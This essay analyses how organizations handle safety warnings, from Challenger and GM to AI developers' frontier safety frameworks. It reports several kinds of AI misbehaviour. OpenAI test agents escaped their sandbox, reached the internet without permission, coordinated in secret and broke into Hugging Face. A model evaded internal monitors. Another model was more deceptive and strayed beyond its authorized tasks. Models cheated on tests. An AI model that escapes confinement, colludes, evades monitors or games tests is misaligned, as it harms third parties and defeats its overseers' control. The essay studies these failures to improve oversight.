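Both readings of the launch decision have some truth. The managers knew that engineers objected, so in that sense they overrode them knowingly. Vaughan argues that they didn't believe they were gambling with lives, and the records support her. Thiokol's engineers had approved the earlier flights, and their case that evening was weak by NASA's usual standards. The coldest launch had produced one of the worst gas leaks, but a launch at 75°F had leaked too. Vaughan is also more persuasive because she abandoned her own starting assumption. But a manager can follow every rule and still make a bad decision under pressure. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that contractors normally had to prove it was safe to fly, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe.

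The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. They had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear relationship between temperature and damage. The commission included the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the results. The comparison would still have been hard to dismiss, but the engineers had only hours to prepare their charts.

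Uncertainty absorption then kept the concern from the officials who made the final decision to launch. NASA's booster managers considered the matter settled and didn't report it to them. The commission found that those officials did not know Thiokol had at first advised against launching. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), an American health agency's abstract of Vaughan's book, lists both normalization and the scattering of knowledge among separate groups as causes.

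### GM's committees

Staff at General Motors passed a warning around for years without anyone taking responsibility for it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM recalled the cars in 2014, more than a decade after the first signs of trouble, and hired the former federal prosecutor Anton Valukas to investigate.

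GM's engineers knew by 2004 that Cobalts were stalling. According to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, they classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue because drivers could still steer and brake, and they didn't realize that the airbags would fail. One GM committee included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognize when a fault in one part affected another, and it might have noticed the airbag problem. Because the committees considered the stalling an inconvenience, they expected a fix to pay for itself, and staff closed the case in 2005 on the ground that none did.

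NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker. Valukas also described what GM employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show who was responsible. The efforts people did make were sometimes feeble. Insurance Journal (2014) mentions a product safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

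GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the investigation had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. That is true only in a narrow sense. Employees had already decided that safety wasn't involved, so they weighed the cost of a new switch against convenience alone and underestimated its benefit.

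Valukas's account warrants caution, partly because his law firm already worked for GM. He found that top executives knew few details, but in a letter to him, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report a "corporate defense against criminal charges" and said it left out documents in which top managers treated stalling as a safety defect. In 2015 GM admitted to prosecutors that it had failed to tell regulators about the defect and had misled consumers, and it paid $900 million. The concealment in that case began in 2012, so confusion could still explain the earlier years of delay, but not the whole delay. GM first counted at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

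### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has told the British government that it and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), recounted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied it and then reversed itself. Microsoft had also been vague in February 2023, when users complained about a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney. It said that its tests in India had used "earlier models", according to Semafor. Microsoft also says that the joint board reviewed GPT-4. Both can be true, since the board could have reviewed the model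 after the Indian test and before its general release.

Microsoft received one early warning on November 23, 2022, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on its support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but it resembled the hostile replies that made headlines three months later. Nobody has established that Gupta was talking to the unapproved version of GPT-4. His post still shows a problem at the first step, recognizing a serious concern, because staff expect routine complaints on a support forum.

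Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Hagey also writes that Altman told the board the joint committee had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, a board member, later found it had approved only one. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", Fortune (2024) reported. Another former director testified in May 2026 that the board had "real doubts" about what Altman told it, according to Piedmont Exedra.

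These accounts come largely from people who voted to fire Altman in 2023. Bret Taylor, who later became OpenAI's chairman, replied to Toner that an outside review had found the firing was not based on concerns about product safety. That finding doesn't settle whether the board was well informed. The board relied on the chief executive to tell it about exceptions to the rules, so it had no way of noticing any he didn't mention.

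### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Loyalty helps by keeping them there long enough for complaints to work.

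In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman. The threat was very effective, and he was back within days, but the employees were not pressing for more caution. The safety staff who resigned in 2024 left a few at a time, and OpenAI could carry on without them. Rosie Campbell, whose team studied the risks of very capable AI, testified at the same trial as the former director. She said she left after OpenAI dissolved the team because she saw no other opening there for that work. People in her position leave mainly because they can no longer do their work there, rather than to protest.

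Critics who stay in an organization can also lose influence. Hirschman noted that officials who doubted the Vietnam War sometimes became the government's accepted dissenters, whose objections colleagues could predict and therefore discount. The same may happen to a safety researcher who objects to every launch, much as it would to a recall coordinator known for being too softhearted.

Departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company, according to Warren and Trahan. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after the press had reported them.

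### When staff go outside

The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, William Saunders, reprinted it in his evidence to the Senate (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). The signatories asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information after other routes had failed.

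The signatories' main legal argument was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many dangers from AI break no law. As an example, Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4. California has since partly closed this gap with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel whose reports reach directors every quarter. But the law protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a danger may not be covered.

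OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024, and Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received and how many had reached the board. Those figures would be better evidence than a handbook of whether warnings at OpenAI get through.

The July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* letter had a different purpose. Its signatories wanted the American government to back an international effort, which even a manager who agreed completely could not have given them. Going outside the company therefore didn't mean that their managers had refused to listen, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown himself two months later. Signing was also safer than in 2024, since a company can't easily punish hundreds of its own staff.

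Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Axios gave no figure for "many", and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But the replies suggest that leaders at both companies already knew of the concern. The employees still lacked a decision, and some may have talked to the press to push for one.

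### What makes escalation likely

An employee's choice can be written as a comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the concern is right, *p* the chance that speaking up changes the outcome if it is, *b* how much the employee cares about preventing the harm, and *c* the personal cost of speaking. The employee speaks if

*q* × *p* × *b* > *c*

Suppose *q* is 30 percent and *b* is 100, in the same units as the cost.

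| Choice | *p* | *q* × *p* × *b* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an attentive manager | 20% | 6 | 2 | Speaks |
| Tell a manager who ignored earlier warnings | 5% | 1.5 | 2 | Keeps quiet |
| Tell the press while still employed | 30% | 9 | 20 | Keeps quiet |
| Tell the press after leaving | 30% | 9 | 5 | Speaks |

An employee with an inattentive manager stays silent until leaving the company and then goes public, though neither the danger nor the employee's opinion of it has changed. This may be why former employees are so prominent among public critics. Managers therefore can't take silence as agreement. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their colleagues were afraid to speak. In such a workplace, a high *c* and a low *p* would both reduce the number of reports.

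Each manager up the line makes the same comparison, and usually has less reason to pass the concern on than the engineer had to raise it. A manager who has only a summary will think the concern less likely to be right than the engineer did, and raising it becomes more disruptive as a launch approaches. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the night before liftoff, when agreeing with them meant stopping a countdown.

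A warning is most likely to get through if it fits a category the organization already takes seriously, which the Cobalt's stalling did not. It also helps if decision-makers receive the evidence along with the conclusion, if there is time to act, and if one named person has to give an answer. The organization can arrange some of this beforehand, for instance by writing down which test results trigger a review, so that nobody needs the courage to ask for one.

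### Too many warnings

If companies simply encouraged employees to escalate more concerns, senior managers might catch fewer serious ones. Suppose employees have 1,000 concerns a year, ten of them serious, and senior managers can examine 50. With a strict filter, employees send up 40 concerns, six of them serious, and managers examine them all. With a loose filter, employees send up 300, nine of them serious. If managers pick 50 of these at random, they will find 1.5 serious ones on average. The share of false alarms also rises from 85 to 97 percent, so managers may stop reading carefully.

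Escalation can also become a way of avoiding responsibility. A manager who passes every doubtful case upward can never be blamed for a wrong decision, but the people who know most about the problem then stop making decisions. GM's committees did something similar by passing cases to one another.

Better sorting of concerns would help, though whoever does the sorting also leaves out some of the uncertainty when passing them on. Developers can also let people below the executives act first, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alarms does. Someone can then stop the model before executives hear about the alarm, and a false alarm uses up some computing time instead of an hour of their attention.

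## Thresholds written down in advance

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had one evening to persuade managers who wanted to go ahead. A company can spare its staff a similar argument by agreeing in advance which results will stop a launch.

March and Simon described arrangements of this kind in *Organizations*. When the alarm rings in a fire station, the crew already knows whether to go and who will drive, because the station settled those questions earlier. Simon later called such choices programmed decisions, in which a recognizable signal sets off a response that the organization has already worked out.

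AI developers have tried to set thresholds in advance through safety frameworks, published policies that specify the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, it won't release the model without filters that block such help. The promise settles what staff will test for, who has to decide and what must happen next. It is also easier to agree on before anyone knows whose product it will delay.

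March and Simon observed that people who have both routine tasks and open-ended ones tend to do the routine ones first, even without much time pressure. A safety test on the release checklist is routine, so it gets done even in a busy week. By the same logic, staff who are busy with the required tests will put off looking for dangers that aren't on the list.

A company can also decide in advance how to treat doubtful results. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if it can solve 60 percent of a large class of hacking tasks, and it tests the model on 100 of them. A model exactly at that level has only about an even chance of scoring 60 or more. If the company imposes safeguards at a score of 50 instead, it will catch such a model about 98 percent of the time, but it will also impose them about half the time on a model that can solve only 50 percent of the tasks. Managers can weigh those two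 errors more calmly before any model has a score.

### From test result to release at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

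Staff first run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group then makes its recommendation to the chief executive, and a board committee oversees the result.

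| Stage | What OpenAI fixed in advance | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which dangers to track | Five criteria, such as that the harm is severe and measurable | Whether a danger meets them |
| Testing | A score for each automated test | Whether the test drew out the model's full ability |
| Advisory group, on capability | The wording of the threshold | Whether all the evidence together shows that the model crossed it |
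| Advisory group, on safeguards | The risk must be "sufficiently" small | How small that is |
| Chief executive | Who makes the decision | Whether to follow the advice and accept the remaining risk |
| Board committee | The power to review | Whether to look, and whether to step in |

Only the testing stage has a number, and the group may disregard it, because OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" at the High level. The framework is therefore far from automatic, and mostly ensures that certain people receive certain documents and have to answer a question.

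That is still useful, because the Safety Advisory Group must consider a Capabilities Report, whereas testers' doubts had no official standing before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so more people can notice if a caveat was dropped as the findings were passed up to management.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's versions

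Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3.

Since February 2026 the policy has listed the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do and, separately, the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, must have outside experts review it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, approves the choice of reviewers. OpenAI's advisory group may ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to.

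Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, as in OpenAI's, reaching a threshold leads to a review in which people at the company judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force that May, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights and a deployment standard meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

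Anthropic activated both on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic said it was still determining this and that models near a threshold take longer to assess. Anthropic treated its doubt as a reason for caution, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

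Anthropic could act quickly because it had already built the safeguards. In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in its public log of policy changes, teams were already working on four layers of protection:

- The company would vet partners who needed looser safeguards, for instance to do safety testing.
- Classifiers, models trained to recognize dangerous content, would check each prompt and answer in real time. They would score an answer as the model wrote it, without waiting for the end.
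- A cheap model would scan conversations afterward and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would find and patch new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

In the garbage can model, solutions also exist before there is an occasion to use them, but the match is largely luck. Here staff built the classifiers for an occasion they expected because of the policy. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy, saying that the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers in order to comply. The company is praising its own rule, but the dates support its account, since the classifiers were built after the requirement was set and before the model arrived.

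The security standard is a less flattering example. On May 14, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed it. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been correcting an unrealistic requirement or weakening one it was about to miss, and outsiders can't tell which. Either way, Anthropic took the policy seriously enough to amend it rather than ignore it.

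Nine months later Anthropic still didn't know whether the safeguards had been necessary. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

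### The Astra finding of August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

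Further tests led OpenAI to designate Astra its first Critical model on September 1. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on that version too, and used two zero-days in the process. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

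The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written little about that standard, except that it must protect against both malicious people and misaligned models. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that point, but had not done so when the August results came in.

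OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28 and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt ended once it had specified stricter controls. A critic could reply that the company wrote the missing standard during the event and then judged that it had met it.

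The evidence for that judgment was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors, one of the safeguards, when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its detailed safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

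It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described it as required by the framework, but also quoted Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI dates its two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident in July. The measures specific to Astra are better evidence of the threshold's effect. Besides the extra monitoring rule of August 7, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

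### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it said it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had fallen short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

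This threshold was based on alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do, whereas the Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure what a model can do. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block a model's wider use inside the company, as part of its safeguards for Astra.

This case is the clearest of the three in one respect, because OpenAI had a finished product and a planned date and gave up both. But OpenAI has not published the pass mark or said when it set one, and it had revised some of its alignment tests by September 22, six days before the announcement. It is therefore unclear whether a rule set before managers saw the results stopped the release, or whether they disliked the results and then described their unease as a pass mark, which would make the decision an ordinary judgment. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was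 fairly short.

### Companies revise their own rules

The people a framework is supposed to restrain can also change it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides whether to adopt them. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

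Anthropic first reviewed its own compliance in October 2024. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and it began to track such gaps. It judged that none of these lapses had mattered much. A three-day delay for better tests is easy to defend, but Anthropic excused its own breach and loosened the rule it had broken.

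OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework made self-improvement a separate category and required a separate report on safeguards. It also removed persuasion, which OpenAI said didn't meet the framework's criteria and raised many problems that needed solutions from society as a whole. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have caught it, but the episode shows how much harm a threshold of thousands of deaths or injuries can exclude.

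OpenAI has been rewriting the framework again since August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the new monitoring because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The protection a threshold offers therefore depends on staff realizing that a model has reached it.

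Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it gave up its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It gave three reasons: test results near a threshold were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, governments had shown little interest in regulation, and the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. In version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

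In place of some hard commitments, Anthropic now publishes goals and grades its own progress. In February it set out to build a system for finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, almost three months early. So a goal can get work done even without a penalty for missing it, at least when staff already have "a technical path in mind", as they did here. Anthropic has also kept changing its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

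### Weaker safeguards if a competitor has them

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit provisions of this kind at six of the thirteen organizations that had frameworks in October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Its 2024 version extended the provision to cases where any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a broad clause in February 2025 and removed it in September, but kept a narrower one about security.

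The argument for these clauses is that protecting a second dangerous model achieves little if one is already available without protection. To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the situation, announce the change, find that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. Its August and September announcements about Astra don't mention using the clause.

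Whether the argument works depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little risk unless the two are more useful together. Accidents, however, increase with the number of users. Suppose safeguards cut serious accidents from one a year per 10 million users to one per 100 million. If a company with 50 million users drops its safeguards, its accidents rise from 0.5 a year to 5. If a competitor with 100 million users then does the same, its accidents rise from 1 to 10, and the two companies' total rises from 6 to 15.

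Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company can verify the facts about a rival. It would have to evaluate the rival's model, though it struggles to evaluate its own, and assess safeguards that the rival may keep secret. If it overestimates the model or misses a safeguard, it will relax its own safeguards for no good reason. Even if its assessment is correct, one careless developer could release many others from their promises at once. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

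### How outsiders score the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment comes from the research group SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

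| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers. The low scores on unknown dangers fit March and Simon's observation about routine work, although companies may also look for such dangers without promising to.

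Like METR's survey, the assessment covers what companies promise, not what they do. Its scoring is partly subjective, SaferAI devised the underlying standard itself, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The assessment is better evidence of how precisely companies commit themselves than of how safe they are. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

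The law may encourage this vagueness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a precise promise is legally riskier than a vague one. OpenAI (2026) covers its legal obligations in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework.

### Did the rules cause the decisions?

A rule changes a decision only if leaders would otherwise have chosen differently. Let *B* be the value they place on a safeguard's benefits, *C* its cost, and *R* the embarrassment and other costs of breaking the rule or openly weakening it. Without a rule, they adopt the safeguard if *B* > *C*. With one, they adopt it if *B* + *R* > *C*. The rule therefore makes a difference when

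*B* < *C* < *B* + *R*

If *B* is 10 and *R* is 5, leaders will adopt a safeguard that costs 8 with or without a rule. They will adopt one that costs 12 only because of the rule. If a safeguard costs 20, they will change the rule.

Anthropic's history fits this well. It adopted the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says came at "reasonable costs", and rewrote its policy when later levels looked likely to cost far more. Vague wording lowers *R* because nobody can be sure that a company has broken a vague promise.

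But the formula treats the cost as fixed, and Anthropic's policy probably mattered mainly because it lowered that cost. If nobody had worked on classifiers before May 2025, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 for months or release it without them. Because staff had started early, Anthropic could release the model with classifiers and avoid that delay. Anthropic's leaders wrote the policy because they already cared about such risks, so they might have funded some of this work anyway. The policy still gave teams a specific target and a reason to meet it before a particular model arrived.

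The threshold had a smaller effect on Astra. OpenAI was already slowing down when it made its finding, and the framework contained no finished plan for a Critical model. The finding did determine which model got the strictest treatment, and it gave OpenAI a recognized category to use when announcing the danger. Leaders can also slow down before a model crosses any threshold, as Anthropic's leaders did when they delayed training in November 2026.

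GPT-6.1 Astra could provide the strongest evidence that a rule overrode a commercial plan, but only if OpenAI published the pass mark for its alignment tests, the model's scores and the date it set the mark.

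## OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has published much more about the Hugging Face incident than about its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident is better evidence of how the company adopts safety practices. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May. By late November, OpenAI had paused training twice, extended its monitoring and rebuilt the environments in which it trains its most capable models.

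In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI records the agents' actions to the minute, but it doesn't identify the staff who made the important decisions and rarely gives their reasons.

### Eight weeks of warnings

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another. Around the same time, the team saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and also found a message board. The staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

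Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. Responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' access. Testing resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet within about a day and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert on July 19 led responders to stop the test, and on July 20 they found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI therefore learned of the attack a week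 after it ended, as Forlini (2026) emphasized in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Who saw the signal | How they classified it | What they decided | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Unknown | Unknown | Which team it was, and whom it told |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Activity belonging to a hacking test | Let the test continue | Their reasons, and whether they consulted a safety team |
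| July 5–7 | Incident responders and their leaders | A security incident | Repair the service and resume testing | Who approved the restart |
| July 16–17 | Staff who read Hugging Face's disclosure | A possible risk to OpenAI's data | Ask Hugging Face about it | Whether anyone suspected OpenAI's own agents |
| July 19–20 | Incident responders | Unexpected model behavior, then an attack by OpenAI's agents | Stop the test and tell Hugging Face | Who made each decision |

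Nobody put the warnings together because different people knew about different ones. The on-call staff knew about a message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that eight days later its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response. Those leaders saw a broken service with a security hole. If they had also known that agents were coordinating in secret and had been going online since May, they would have had more reason to ask what the agents were trying to do before restarting the test.

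OpenAI hasn't explained the decision of June 27. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so suspicious network activity from it looked normal. Staff were also used to models that cheat. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in all leading models and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. That kind of experience leads to the normalization of deviance. The responders may also have considered only whether the activity threatened the company's network, which was their job, and left the agents' intentions to somebody else.

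Judging the on-call staff by one alert would be unfair. If they received 300 alerts a quarter, for example, and stopped a test for half a day to investigate each one, the company would lose 150 days of testing. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff closed that spring without harm. But the responders could have let the test run and still passed the alert to people who study model behavior, which would have taken little time.

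OpenAI has criticized how it handled the warnings. In the technical report, it wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it changed "could" to "should" and added that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. OpenAI made these admissions against its own interest, while state officials were investigating it, so they are fairly trustworthy.

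### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, responders blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run for longer.

Some of the measures that followed were already in use. OpenAI or other industries had already proposed or begun to develop others, and the rest have no public record before July.

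| Measure | Before the incident | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and automated reviewers that keep agents within bounds | In use on released products | OpenAI made prompt and review safeguards a condition for restarting research models |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | In use on most internal coding agents and many large training runs | OpenAI required it for all training and tests with tools on its more capable models |
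| Limits on network access | Proposed as a default in May 2026 | OpenAI enforced them with several independent controls |
| Alignment training at more stages | In development | OpenAI extended it to more training runs |
| Safety documentation before training continues | Proposed, and standard practice in some other industries | OpenAI published guidelines in September |
| A 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts | New | In use by August |
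| Rules on which model behavior staff must escalate | New, though a general incident plan existed | In development in August |
| Offline environments for training the most capable models | New | In use by October |
| A central system for stopping research runs | New | Announced in November |

OpenAI had a good reason for leaving some product safeguards out of the test. It wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and a filter that blocks hacking would have distorted the result. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had left the safeguards off intentionally. The safeguards would have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that running ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into off-limits infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

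That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can watch a model without stopping it or changing its score. OpenAI already had monitors but did not run them on these tests, because it had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest. Staff apparently thought a sandboxed test was safe enough without them.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI studied the incident itself to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior, and a monitor usually does better on a case its makers have already examined. Staff would also have had to act on the alert. When a different tool alerted them on June 27, they let the test continue.

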